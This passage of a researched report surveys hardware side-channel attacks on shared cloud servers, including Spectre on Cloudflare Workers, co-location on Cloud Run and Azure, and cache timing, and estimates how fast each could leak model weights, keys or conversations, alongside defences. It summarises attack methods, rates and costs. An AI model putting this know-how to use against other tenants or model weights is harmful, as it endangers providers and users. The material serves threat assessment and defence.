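The attacking script gets around the frozen clock by asking another program to record the time before and after each measurement. That program can run on the same server, but even a computer about 1,200 kilometres away gave usable results. Individual readings can be off by a few tenths of a millisecond to several milliseconds, while a cache hit and a cache miss differ by only a few nanoseconds. To widen that difference, the script uses a pattern of memory accesses in which one cached line causes a long series of further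 misses. The difference reaches about 0.4 milliseconds before other processor activity disturbs the cache. The attacker can make it as large as needed by repeating the sequence and adding up the differences.

Stopping the local clock or making it less precise therefore only slows such an attack. Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that a provider cannot prevent this kind of timing as long as scripts can contact other computers.

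In a test where Cloudflare's engineers supplied the address to read, the script read 12 bits a second, and 99.16 per cent of them were correct. Reading a 200-character token (1,600 bits) once at that speed would take a little over two minutes and get about 13 bits wrong, so the attacker would have to reread at least parts of it. In the full attack, the script found the token by following pointers. Schwarzl and colleagues report similar speed and accuracy for reading the token, but no total time.

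The researchers also ran the tests at night, when the server's processor was only 10 to 25 per cent busy, to get the best possible results. The attack failed more often at busier times, but an attacker could wait for a quiet period or choose a data centre where it is night.

Schwarzl and Pedersen give two reasons why Cloudflare's detection system missed the attack in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*. First, the system isolated a suspicious script only after the script had finished, and regular messages could keep the attacking script running for more than 20 hours. Second, the system compared the number of wrong branch predictions with a measure of how much code the script used. The constant messages to the timer raised that measure, so the script looked like an ordinary one that used the network heavily.

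Cloudflare had blocked the published attack before the paper appeared. The research dates from 2024 and early 2025, and in September 2025 the company began protecting each customer's memory with hardware keys. A script that tries to read memory protected by a different key causes an error, even during transient execution. A process has only about 12 keys available for this, so if keys were assigned at random, a script would share its key with about one neighbour in 12. Cloudflare therefore combines the keys with a V8 feature that limits how far a script's pointers can reach, and assigns the keys so that no two customers within that range share one.

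The company also changed its detection system to handle long-running scripts. Schwarzl and Pedersen caution that neither the V8 feature nor the hardware keys stop every form of Spectre. They report no sign that anyone had used the attack in the previous three years, but this is weak reassurance because the detection system running for much of that time had not detected their own attack.

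## How hard is it to share hardware with the model one wants to attack?

Researchers with ordinary customer accounts on two public clouds got a program onto the same server as a chosen victim in every attempt, at a cost of no more than about $27 per attempt. The largest commercial language models are much harder to reach this way because each one probably fills whole servers, leaving no room for another customer's program.

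Most of the attacks described so far begin with the attacker already on the victim's hardware. Hertogh and colleagues, for example, rented entire servers and ran both attacker and victim on them. In practice, the attacker's chance of success is the chance of getting onto the victim's hardware multiplied by the chance that the attack then works. The chance of success is therefore zero against a model that never shares hardware, even if the attack always works in the laboratory.

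### What each attack has to share

| Shared hardware | Attacks that need it | Who is usually in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Same core | Weiss and colleagues' attack on the output table; GateBleed; the CPU version of MoEcho | Another program on a desktop; another user of a shared server |
| Same processor | Flush+Reload on the embedding table; DeepCache; THOR | The same, and for some attacks a cloud tenant with a small virtual machine or a serverless program |
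| Same GPU | Identifying a model from turn lengths or kernel launches | A tenant who rents part of a GPU; another user of a shared server |
| Same GPU link | NVBleed | Someone using another GPU in the same server |
| Nothing, only access to the API | FeatureBleed; Hertzbleed; GateBleed's remote Spectre attack | Any customer |

An attacker who shares only a processor with the model can sometimes learn more than one who shares a core. Gao and colleagues' attack works from any core and recovered more text than Weiss and colleagues' did, but it needs a shared file, so cloud tenants cannot normally use it.

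### Landing beside a chosen customer

In a serverless cloud, customers supply a program and the provider decides which servers run it and how many copies to start. Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024, *Everywhere All at Once*) tested whether a customer of one such service, Google Cloud Run, could still get a program onto the same server as a chosen victim. The attacker used only functions open to every customer, and the researchers also owned the two victim accounts. They ran the test in three American data centres, three times for each victim, on different days.

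The attacker shared a machine with at least one copy of the victim's program every time. For each victim account, the table shows what share of the victim's 100 copies ran on the same machine as the attacker. The older environment, which was the default at the time, runs programs in containers, and the newer one uses small virtual machines.

| Data centre | Servers found | Copies reached, older environment | Copies reached, newer environment | Cost of one attack (older environment) |
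|---|---|---|---|---|
| us-east1 | 474 | 97.7% and 99.7% | 87.3% and 88.7% | $24 |
| us-central1 | 1,702 | 61.3% and 90.0% | 40.7% and 75.3% | $23 |
| us-west1 | 199 | 100% and 100% | 96.0% and 97.3% | $27 |

The perfect success rate applies to victims with many copies, since the attacker needs to find only one. The smallest victim the researchers tested had 20 copies. For a small service that runs a single copy, the shares in the table are a better guide, and they fall as low as 41 per cent in the largest data centre.

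Success also depended on knowing how Google distributes programs. When the researchers started 4,800 copies of their own program without using this knowledge, they reached none of the victim's copies in four of the six combinations of victim and data centre. They reached 81 and 100 per cent in the other two, where the accounts happened to use many of the same servers. A change in Google's placement rules could therefore make the attack much less effective, and the researchers reported their findings in August 2023. The price also excludes some preparation, because Google limits new accounts to a few copies and raises the limit only after months of steady use.

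Results were similar on Azure Functions, Microsoft's equivalent service. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) tried five times to share a server with a victim and succeeded each time. Their program ran on 230 servers on average, including 1.8 of the few running the victim's program. All their Azure experiments cost less than 25 dollars in total.

In both studies, the victim ran a test program that helped the researchers confirm that the attacker and victim shared a server. A real attacker, who may have programs running on hundreds of servers, has to find the victim without that help, by recognising its activity among that of all the other users.

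### Reading a key through the noise

*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem, again on Cloud Run. The victim signed messages with ECDSA, using an outdated version of the OpenSSL encryption library. Each signature needs a fresh secret number, called a nonce, and anyone who learns enough bits of several nonces can calculate the private key. The attacker ran on a different core from the victim and used Prime+Probe on the directory that tracks every core's private caches.

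The first difficulty was time. A program on Cloud Run may stay on one server for only a few minutes, but preparing to monitor the whole cache of a busy server would have taken at least 14.6 hours with the best earlier methods. The researchers cut this to 2.4 minutes. They also found a faster way to reset a cache set after each reading, so that noise from other tenants interrupted the monitoring only briefly. In a test with accesses one microsecond apart, their method detected 84 per cent of the accesses, compared with 15 per cent for the better of two earlier methods.

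They recognised the victim by its rhythm. The signing code touched one cache set about every 4,850 cycles, which on a 2 GHz processor is

2,000,000,000 / 4,850 ≈ 412,000 times a second.

In one example, the attacker recorded 50 accesses to the victim's set and 48 to an unrelated set, too similar to tell the sets apart by count. But only the recording of the victim's set had a strong component at the expected frequency. By checking for that frequency, the attacker found the right set in 94 per cent of trials, after 6 seconds on average. This result assumes that the attacker knows the layout of the victim's library, which is realistic for software that anyone can download.

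The researchers then tried the whole attack on 52 pairs of programs that already shared a server. They found a signal in 47 pairs and recovered a median of 81 per cent of the nonce bits (the average was 68 per cent), with 3 per cent of the recovered bits wrong. For a 571-bit nonce, the median is about 463 bits, about 14 of them wrong. Each attack took 19 seconds on average. The researchers report only nonce recovery and cite earlier work for deriving a private key from the nonces.

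They did not attack an AI model, and their method suits a victim that repeats one revealing step at a known rate. A neural network also runs regular loops, so an attacker might be able to identify its architecture this way, as DeepCache did in the laboratory. Reading a conversation looks much harder, because the attacker would have to monitor thousands of table rows at once, without a shared file to show which row the model had read.

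### What providers let tenants share

AWS gives the most explicit account of how it divides a processor. According to *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, a standard virtual machine keeps its own cores and memory for as long as it runs, so customers never share a core or, with one exception among older machines, an L2 cache. This prevents one customer from using GateBleed or the attack by Weiss and colleagues against another. On cheaper "burstable" machines, two customers may use the same core in turn, and AWS clears the core's state at each switch. None of the burstable types that AWS names has AMX, so GateBleed does not apply to them either.

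Smaller virtual machines can, however, share the L3 cache, though AWS says they use the same cache lines only at different times. That is little protection against Prime+Probe, in which the attacker's and victim's programs take turns using the same part of the cache. The processor layout that AWS reports lets a customer work out whether a virtual machine is large enough to have an L3 cache to itself. On a typical Intel server with two processors, a virtual machine half the size of the server takes up one whole processor, including its L3 cache.

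Azure also keeps tenants from using a core simultaneously. According to Microsoft (2018), its scheduler gives a virtual machine both threads of a core at once and flushes the L1 cache before another virtual machine takes over. Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* describes leaks within a core as comprehensively mitigated, but acknowledges that attackers can also exploit cache directories to get information across cores, which is how the Cloud Run attack worked.

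Google's documents are less definite about neighbours. Google Cloud's *CPU platforms* guarantees that virtual processors never share a physical core if the customer's virtual machine sees them as separate cores, but this covers only processors within one virtual machine. For some machine types, Google assigns physical processors on demand and moves virtual machines between servers as their needs change, according to Google Cloud's *dynamic resource management*. Such a move would interrupt an attack that takes hours. Ahmed (2020) explained in a Google Cloud discussion group that virtual processors on the smallest types take turns on one core. Google appears to use core scheduling, according to tests by Hertogh and colleagues.

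Google Cloud describes Cloud Run's servers as "multi-tenant" in its *Security design overview* and promises "strict isolation" between customers' programs in *Cloud Run for multi-tenant platforms running untrusted code*. Both can be true because that isolation does not cover the shared cache.

Tenants who rent part of a GPU share it in the ways described earlier. A tenant who rents a whole GPU doesn't share it, though another tenant may use the next GPU in the same server.

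### Which AI systems have neighbours

A model on a personal computer is the easiest to reach, because instead of having to influence where a cloud provider places their program, the attacker only has to get the user to install a plug-in or an application. The attacks that recovered the most text all start from such a program.

On university clusters, several users' jobs often run on one server under the same operating system, without virtual machines between them, and the job list may show which server each user is on. Research groups also often keep copies of popular models in shared folders, which would provide the common file that Flush+Reload needs. An attacker needs an account, so there are few possible suspects. Some clusters give each job a whole server, so no other job shares the hardware while it runs.

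Companies can create the same situation inside a cloud machine they rent. The provider separates one customer's machine from another's, but it does not separate the programs inside. *Product Status*, Google's 2019 notice about MDS, warned that programs from untrusted sources were vulnerable to one another if a customer ran them on one virtual machine, or in containers on one server of Google's Kubernetes service. Microsoft's *Guidance for mitigating silicon based micro-architectural and speculative execution side-channel vulnerabilities* gives the example of a business that runs scripts uploaded by its own customers. An AI service that runs users' code beside its model would be in this position.

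The Cloud Run and Azure results apply most directly to serverless inference, which runs small models on processors shared with other customers. Neither study tested a serverless GPU. Fractional GPUs also suit small models, but nobody has reported how often an attacker can get placed on the same GPU as a chosen victim.

Large commercial models are harder to share hardware with because they can take up a whole server. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A common type of AI server has eight H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in all, so the model does not fit. At 8 bits per parameter it fits, but the weights alone need six of the eight GPUs, and the service also needs memory for the conversations in progress. A company that rents or owns the entire server also has its CPUs to itself.

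This is an inference from memory sizes, because companies seldom publish how they place their largest models. It also applies only to the servers that run the model. The login system, the store of encryption keys and the smaller models that screen prompts could all run on ordinary shared machines. Customers of a large model also still share the model itself, so attacks that only require timing its replies remain possible.

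### Is the threat practical?

Cloud providers have doubted both that an attacker can get onto the same hardware as a chosen victim and that a signal can be detected through the noise. According to Zhao and colleagues, an AWS security paper rules out Prime+Probe on the last-level cache as impractical. Microsoft's researchers write that Azure protects its customers against "currently practical" attacks, which leaves open what counts as practical. Google classed the Cloud Run placement findings as an abuse risk and passed them to its Trust & Safety team. Microsoft did not consider the Azure findings a vulnerability because it already had defences against side channels. Shao and colleagues reply that those defences act only after the attacker is on the victim's hardware and do not prevent that placement.

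Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2025) combined both halves of their Cloud Run work in *From Colocation to Exfiltration* and concluded that they had refuted the belief that such attacks are impractical. They have good evidence on the two points that providers doubted. They could get onto a victim's host cheaply and reliably, and they recovered key bits despite the noise of a production server. Hertogh and colleagues' attack on Google's production hosts, which read another tenant's stored data, also supports their conclusion.

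That attack also makes placement matter less, because an attacker who would accept any customer's secrets doesn't need to share a server with a particular one. According to Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025), the attacker needs no prior knowledge of the victims and can find out which other customers are on the server. But the placement results come from serverless programs, and Hertogh and colleagues used ordinary virtual machines, so nobody has shown placement and the attack working together.

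The providers' best remaining argument is that the signing code in the Cloud Run attack was obsolete, and that newer encryption libraries avoid memory accesses that depend on a secret. Google Cloud has long advised customers to keep these libraries up to date, and Microsoft hardens its own. A customer who follows that advice has much less to fear from a cache attack on a key. The argument does not apply to AI, because the software that runs models is usually not designed to hide its memory accesses. The obstacles to attacking a small model on a shared server are therefore the noise and the lack of a shared file. Researchers have already overcome the noise for a simpler target.

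### What a tenant can see and change

A tenant has few ways to find out who else is on the server. Many attack detectors depend on the processor's activity counters. But Daneshmand, Kermabon-Bobinnec and colleagues report in *PROBE+DETECT+MITIGATE (PDM)* that AWS disables these counters on shared machines because an attacker could use them too. A tenant also can't list the host's programs, since that would expose other customers.

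Only the host can apply most of the fixes described earlier, such as core scheduling and cache flushing. A tenant can update the operating system inside the virtual machine, but that only protects the programs in it from one another. Even to turn off SMT on their own Azure machine, tenants have to ask Microsoft support and restart the machine. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that providers have little incentive to install patches that reduce performance while customers are unaware of the problem. A tenant's only reliable option is to pay for a server with no other tenants, as discussed in a later section.

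Daneshmand and colleagues built a partial alternative that uses the attackers' method. A thread inside the tenant's program repeatedly times reads of its secret data. An unexpectedly slow read suggests that somebody has pushed the data out of the cache, and an unexpectedly fast one that somebody has made the processor load it. After an alarm, the program disguises its cache use or encrypts the data in memory. On AWS Fargate, a serverless service, the detector caught at least 98.63 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms in at most 0.83 per cent of cases. The slowdown on a standard set of test programs was at most 2.47 per cent.

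The detector covers Prime+Probe and Spectre, but not MDS, L1TF or attacks on address translations, because these leave the victim's cached data in place. It would miss GateBleed for the same reason. It also has to keep checking every address it protects. The embedding table of Llama-3.1-8B occupies about 16 million cache lines, compared with a few for an encryption key, and that is far too many to check between tokens.

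## Which secrets of a model could these channels carry out, and how fast?

At the fastest rates demonstrated on patched machines, an attacker could copy a key in seconds or minutes after finding it, but would need decades or more to copy a large model's weights. A stolen key or password might still give access to the stored weights, though no published attack has done this. Before Intel and Linux developers fixed one flaw in 2025, an attacker could have used it to copy a large model's weights in about two months.

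### The size of each secret

| Secret | Approximate size | Closest result so far | Attacker and shared hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights of a large model | 100 gigabytes (50 billion weights at 16 bits) | None | None |
| Partial facts about weights | Up to 1 bit per weight for a map of zeros | Every zero among 64 weights | Local user on the same server who can query the model |
| Architecture | Under 1 kilobyte | Nearly every layer and setting of image networks with up to 138 million parameters | Local process using the same L3 cache |
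| Name of a known model | 4.3 bits for one of 20 | F1 score of 94% for models of up to about 3 billion parameters | Tenant in another partition of the same GPU |
| Prompts and answers | About 2 kilobytes for 2,000 characters | Answers 94.8% similar to the originals, from models with 3 to 10 billion parameters | Local process sharing the model's file and the processor |
| Training membership | At most 1 bit per record | 81% accuracy on a small 24-layer model | Local process on the same core that can query the model |
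| Keys and credentials | 16 to 256 bytes | A web server's private key | Cloud tenant on the same server |

Even a fast channel can leak only secrets that affect it. Gao and colleagues' attack on the embedding table can collect up to 15 bits per token from a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary. At 100 tokens a second, that is 1,500 bits a second, about 70,000 times THOR's rate. But the attack reveals only which rows of the table the model reads, not the numbers in them.

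The membership attack also reveals less than its accuracy suggests. If half the records tested were in the training set, each answer would give the attacker about 0.3 bits, because the attack misses 22 per cent of the training records and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the others.

### Dividing size by rate

The simplest estimate of how long a theft would take is

time = size / rate.

The table applies it to the attacks whose rates appeared in earlier sections.

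| Attack | Rate | 32-byte key | 2,000-byte conversation | 100 gigabytes of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMScape (cloud tenant) | 32 bytes/s | 1 second | 1 minute | 99 years |
| TONTOU (local user) | 5.47 bytes/s | 6 seconds | 6 minutes | 580 years |
| Attack on Cloudflare Workers (another customer's script) | 12 bits/s | 21 seconds | 22 minutes | 2,100 years |
| L1TF Reloaded (cloud tenant) | 1 byte/s | 32 seconds | 33 minutes | 3,200 years |
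| GateBleed's remote Spectre attack (remote user) | 0.07 bits/s | 1 hour | 2.6 days | 360,000 years |
| Collide+Power with timing only (local user) | 0.065 bits/hour | 164 days | 28 years | 1.4 billion years |
| THOR (local user) | 76.8 bits/hour | Cannot read it | Cannot read it | 1,500 years for only the zeros among a billion weights |

These times assume that a single attacker already knows where the data is and reads it at a constant rate without errors, so real attacks take longer. Hertogh and colleagues stole a web server's 256-byte key from another virtual machine. At one byte a second, reading the key should have taken a little over four minutes. It took about 24 minutes on average, and the whole attack took 14.2 hours, 200 times the estimate.

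Errors would do more damage to a model than to a key. If 5 per cent of bytes are wrong, nearly 10 per cent of 16-bit weights contain an error, or almost 5 billion weights in a 100-gigabyte file. One wrong byte can turn a small weight into an enormous one. Hertogh and colleagues could check their key for errors, but a thief couldn't tell from a single weight whether it was correct, and so would have to read everything several times.

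Many attackers working together could shorten the theft. If 1,000 of them each read a different part of the file, they would finish in 36 days at 32 bytes a second each, or in a little over three years at one byte a second each. Each would need a place on a server that holds a copy of the weights in ordinary memory. Large models usually run on GPUs, which keep the weights in their own memory, and the CPU attacks in the table do not read GPU memory.

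### When the patches are missing

Much faster attacks worked until recently. *Training Solo*, from the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, describes how to bypass the barriers that stop one program from causing false branch predictions in another. The attacker gets the kernel's own code to cause the false predictions. On several generations of Intel processors, including second- and third-generation Xeons, the attack read kernel memory at up to 17 kilobytes a second. Another version read a hypervisor's memory at 8.5 kilobytes a second.

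Leaking 100 gigabytes would take 68 days at the faster of those rates and 136 days at the slower. An 8-billion-parameter model, which needs 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, would take 11 days at the faster rate. Intel and the Linux developers released fixes in 2025, but a server without them is still exposed.

Another flaw followed in September 2026. Linux turns small filter programs into machine code, and when it deletes one, the processor may apply its branch predictions for the old code to whatever replaces it. An attack called Branch Target Reuse lets an ordinary user exploit this to read kernel memory on recent Intel processors. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives an expected rate of 5.7 kilobytes a second on one type of core, while Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* puts the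 Linux demonstration at about 8 bytes a second. Stealing 100 gigabytes would take about 200 days at the first rate and 400 years at the second. Linux now has fixes for this flaw too.

Patches therefore prevent bulk theft only while they are complete and installed. An attacker who found the next such flaw before anyone else could have months to use it, but would have to keep reading data without mistakes for most of that time.

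The secret part of a model can also be much smaller than the model. A company that adapts an open model sometimes stores its changes in a separate file called an adapter. A 20-megabyte adapter would take about a week to copy at 32 bytes a second, or about 20 minutes at 17 kilobytes a second.

Covert channels can be faster still. The best of the cache channels listed in the first section carries 3,690 kilobits of correct data a second, enough to move 100 gigabytes in two and a half days. But the sender must be a program that can already read the weights. An attacker who had planted one would normally send the weights over the network, and would need a covert channel only if the network blocked the transfer.

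### From a stolen key to the weights

A thief who stole the right credential through a side channel could use it to download the weights. At one gigabit per second, 100 gigabytes would take about 13 minutes. For a large model, leaking a small secret is therefore a more serious risk than leaking the weights themselves through the channel, provided that the secret gives access to the weights.

None of the keys stolen so far would have given a thief access to a model's weights. VMScape exposed a disk-encryption key, but a tenant can use the attack only on the software that serves their own virtual machine. The key from Google Cloud lets a thief impersonate a web server, not decrypt files. The token that researchers stole on Cloudflare's servers comes closest, because a token can authorise a download, but the researchers had placed it there themselves.

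TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse both extracted the hash of the administrator's password, which is a scrambled form of it. An ordinary user who steals the hash must still guess the password, which may be quick if it is weak but not if it is long and random. If the guess succeeds and the machine accepts that password for logging in, the user becomes its administrator and can copy any model stored on it as fast as the disk allows. For a small model on a shared university server, this may be the most direct way to use a timing channel to get the weights.

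A commercial developer has more ways to block this attack. The thief must steal the encrypted file as well as the decryption key, and the developer can keep the main key in a hardware security module, a device that uses the key without releasing it. The server that loads the model still needs a secret in its own memory, usually a key for that one file or a temporary credential for the storage service. It can erase that secret once the model is running, which leaves the attacker only a short time to find it.

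Temporary credentials protect less than their short lifetimes suggest. They often expire within hours, sooner than the 14.2 hours that Hertogh and colleagues needed on average, but nearly all of that time was spent locating the hypervisor's array and then the victim in memory. After that, the attacker could read a newly issued credential in minutes, and a credential valid for an hour would last long enough to download the file.

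The storage service can still stop the thief by refusing requests from unknown machines or requiring a second person's approval, and it can raise an alarm when somebody copies a very large file. Limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second would lengthen the download from 13 minutes to 28 hours. A cloud tenant can reach the credential only if it is on a machine the tenant shares.

Some designs protect a large model with a small secret. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a common approach in which an untrusted GPU does the heavy calculation and a trusted execution environment (TEE) manages the security. The whole GPU then doesn't need protection, but an attacker may need to extract only the small secrets inside the TEE.

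### How much does partial knowledge help?

An attacker who can query a model does not need to recover every weight through a side channel to copy it. In a 2026 post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Adnan Siraj Rakin of Binghamton University argues that attackers should aim for a copy that behaves like the original. The post, *Spilling the Neural Tea*, concludes that no existing side channel can "scalably and predictably" recover the parameters of models with billions of weights. But it suggests that coarse facts, such as the weights' signs, which weights are zero and how many bits each weight uses, could help an attacker train a copy by other means.

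Timing channels may reveal some of these facts. THOR found zeros, and Kalyanapu and colleagues list a place in llama.cpp, a program for running language models, where the number format of the weights determines whether the matrix unit runs. Timing could therefore reveal the format. Nobody has measured how many queries such facts would save. Rakin writes that coarse information is often sufficient, but also that researchers still need to study how much it contributes. The training-based methods it would support usually need some of the victim's training data, a requirement Rakin accepts may be unrealistic.

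In THOR's test, spending 50 minutes on timing to map which weights are zero is worthwhile only if the service disguises its outputs, as Dizani and colleagues assumed. The test used a single-layer network, so an attacker who saw the exact output could set one input to 1 and the rest to 0 and read off one weight at a time. That would reveal the sizes and signs of all 64 weights in about 65 queries.

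Queries alone can recover larger networks under the right conditions. *Model Extraction from Neural Networks* (Schneier, 2024) reprints the summary of an attack on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. The attack took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer, whereas an earlier approach would have had to search 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Attacks of this kind exploit ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero. Each neuron therefore has a point where it switches on, and the attacker works out the weights from the inputs that reach those points.

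This method does not extend to modern models. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) explain in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that it needs very precise arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and fairly small, simple networks. They could not apply it to their own 16-bit image networks.

A side channel can sometimes provide information that queries don't. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, combined a side channel with queries to copy networks that output only their final answer. About 96 per cent of the misleading inputs they designed on the copies also fooled the originals. The original networks ran on small embedded devices, so the result supports the principle but doesn't show that the attack works on shared cloud servers.

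An attacker gains most easily by learning which model the victim runs. If it is an unmodified open model, the attacker can download the public weights, study the model in private and look for inputs that mislead it. If the victim has adapted an open model, the public version is still a good starting point for a copy.

### Why exact weights are so hard to recover

Even perfect measurements of power consumption may not be enough to recover a network exactly. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who observes, without noise, how many bits are set or change at every step of a calculation, a far more precise measurement than any software attack achieves. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten recordings to find an AES encryption key, but may need more than 150,000 to recover a simple neural network.

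One reason is rounding. A 16-bit number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.0078. If a running total is 8 and the model adds either 0.001 or 0.003, the result rounds to 8 both times, so the two weights look identical. The data also varies less in the deeper layers, so the attacker has fewer differences to compare.

A working copy is easier to make. The simulated attacker matched the original's accuracy with 5,000 recordings for an eight-layer network and 20,000 for the 11-layer VGG-11. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by the researchers' count, 200,000 recordings were not enough to do so. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million recordings. The number of recordings grew exponentially with depth, while the total number of weights seemed to matter little. Estimates based on file size are therefore optimistic for any attack that has to infer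 weights from calculations instead of reading them from memory.

Attackers with physical access do better, but not yet well enough to copy a large model. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) extracted parameters from a GPU's tensor cores, which multiply matrices, by measuring electromagnetic emissions close to the chip. Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, note that earlier work either recovered a few weights or assumed that the attacker already knew the preceding weights.

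### What the host's administrator can recover

Attackers who control the host have recovered actual weights even from models that run in a TEE.

*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on a small network in an SGX enclave. A network multiplies and adds, then passes each result through an activation function. Software often runs different code for this function depending on the range the value falls in. The administrator can see which memory pages the enclave uses and so can tell which code ran.

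Take an invented neuron that calculates w × x + b, where the attacker chooses x, and suppose the software changes code when the result passes 5 or −5. If the changes occur at x = 2 and x = −3, then

2w + b = 5 and −3w + b = −5,

so w is 2 and b is 1. The attacker can find each change by repeatedly halving the range of possible inputs, and 20 halvings narrow it about a million-fold. The real attack needed around 20 runs per weight after calibration, compared with about 100 for an earlier method that used only queries. It recovered the whole first layer of a network with 11 inputs, but only some parameters from deeper layers.

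In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) sought weights that would make a working copy of a model, not the model's exact weights. The model ran in a virtual machine protected by SEV, AMD's memory encryption. The host could read the encrypted memory and tell when a value repeated at an address, because the same value there produced the same ciphertext. From these patterns, a second neural network generated weights for a copy. The copies were right on 77 to 97 per cent of test examples, and the attacker did not need to know the victim model's structure or have valid data for it.

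An ordinary user cannot carry out either attack, because both depend on watching the victim's memory from the host, without the noise that a cloud tenant has to average out. But they do show that a TEE alone may not protect a model's weights from the machine's owner.

### Easier routes, and what is at stake

A thief would probably try other routes before a timing channel. RAND, an American research organisation, examined these routes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 distinct attack methods in its summary of the same name and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. RAND sorts the methods into nine categories. The first two, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*, are running unauthorised code and compromising existing credentials. Either can let a thief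 copy the whole weights file at network speed. A timing channel is only one of several ways to obtain a credential, and some of the others, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, require no shared hardware.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the successor study, covers the methods and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 ways to steal them, and the experts consulted rated human spying and other non-technical means as highly feasible for every class of attacker. That rating does not apply directly to weights, because a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while know-how spreads through conversations, documents and code. But weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, according to the study.

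RAND calls a model's weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Someone who steals them avoids the cost of training, which Rakin puts at more than 100 million dollars for GPT-4. The thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits and retrain it to answer requests it would have refused. The developer can't revoke the stolen copy as it could a stolen key. In December 2023 Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's interim report on the subject, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models could plausibly have significant national security importance within two years, for example because someone might misuse them to develop biological weapons.

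A stolen model is worth less the longer the theft takes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, after the three years that 1,000 attackers would need at one byte a second, anyone could train an equally good model with less than a twentieth of the original computing power. The thief also needs hardware to run the stolen model, so a state or a large company could make more use of a very large model than a lone hacker could.

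## Would partitioning, confidential computing or separate hardware close the channels?

Only separate hardware closes every channel between users, though partitioning closes some of them. Confidential computing protects a model mainly from the machine's owner, and Intel and AMD leave customers to handle cache timing in their own software.

A defence can remove the hardware state that two programs share, hide the signal in it, or detect the attack. Removing the shared state is the most reliable because it works no matter how well the attacker measures. A hidden signal can reappear through another effect, as power consumption did after RAPL was restricted. A detector reacts only after an attack has begun and recognises only certain kinds of attack.

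### Dividing the cache and memory bandwidth

Server processors from Intel and AMD have controls that stop one busy program from slowing down the others. Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) restricts a group of programs to certain slots in each set of the L3 cache, and a refinement gives code and data separate slots. Memory Bandwidth Allocation (MBA) caps how fast a group can move data between the L3 cache and main memory. Two other features measure how much of the cache each group occupies and how much data it moves. Only the host's administrator can use these controls.

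CAT gives each tenant separate cache slots, which removes the shared state that Prime+Probe needs. Flush+Reload can still work, because a program can read a shared line even if the line sits in another tenant's slots. CAT divides only the L3 cache, and the attack on Google Cloud Run used the directory that tracks each core's private caches, so CAT might not have stopped it. MBA removes less because it caps bandwidth without reserving any, so tenants who stay below their caps still compete for the same memory.

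*A Systematic Look at Quality-of-Service Feature Effects on Side Channels* (Neela, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the administrator misuses these controls. The victim was a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE, on a Zen 4 server. Each group's bandwidth counter goes up with every 64-byte line the group moves, and the researchers read it 100 times a second. A key press inside the virtual machine caused a visible burst of traffic, even when the user was more than 7,000 kilometres away. The table gives F1 scores for the two spying tests and covert-channel rates in bytes.

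| Test | Little or no restriction | With a control |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting key presses | 89% | 96% with the smallest cache share; 76.5% with the tightest bandwidth cap |
| Recognising one of 20 websites | 45% | 66–77% with less cache; 72% with the tightest bandwidth cap |
| Prime+Probe covert channel | 26.57 kilobytes/s with 15 cache slots | 60.54 kilobytes/s with five slots |
| Covert channel through the bandwidth cap | None | 205 bytes/s |

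A smaller cache share makes the victim fetch the same data from memory more often, so the counter reveals more. The bandwidth cap made key presses harder to detect but websites easier to recognise.

An ordinary tenant could not carry out the two spying attacks, because a tenant cannot read the counters. The covert channel through the bandwidth cap is more relevant to tenants, because the receiver only had to time its own reads, which any tenant can do. Programs in one group share a cap, so when one uses up the bandwidth, the others wait. At the lowest cap, the time for a single memory read rose from 360 cycles to 3,500. A provider who put two tenants in one group would therefore probably create this channel, which did not exist at the default setting. Prime+Probe also became faster only because both programs were confined to the same few slots.

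Partitioning therefore helps against other tenants only if each tenant has its own group, and it slows programs down. A browser ran at half its normal speed with a single cache slot and at a tenth with the tightest bandwidth cap. On AMD's EPYC processors, a provider can avoid some of this slowdown by giving a tenant a whole group of cores, since each group has its own L3 cache.

Neela and colleagues note that Intel did not intend CAT as a security mechanism. They propose that future processors cap bandwidth separately for each core and tie cache slots to the protected virtual machine so that a hostile host cannot reassign them. AMD replied in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026) that all these attacks fall outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent.

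### What confidential computing promises

Confidential computing is mostly meant to protect a virtual machine from its host. Intel says TDX isolates a virtual machine from the hypervisor and all other software outside it. SEV-SNP prevents the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's data, changing it or replacing it with an older copy. For side channels, Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* promises protection only against "certain speculative side channel attacks".

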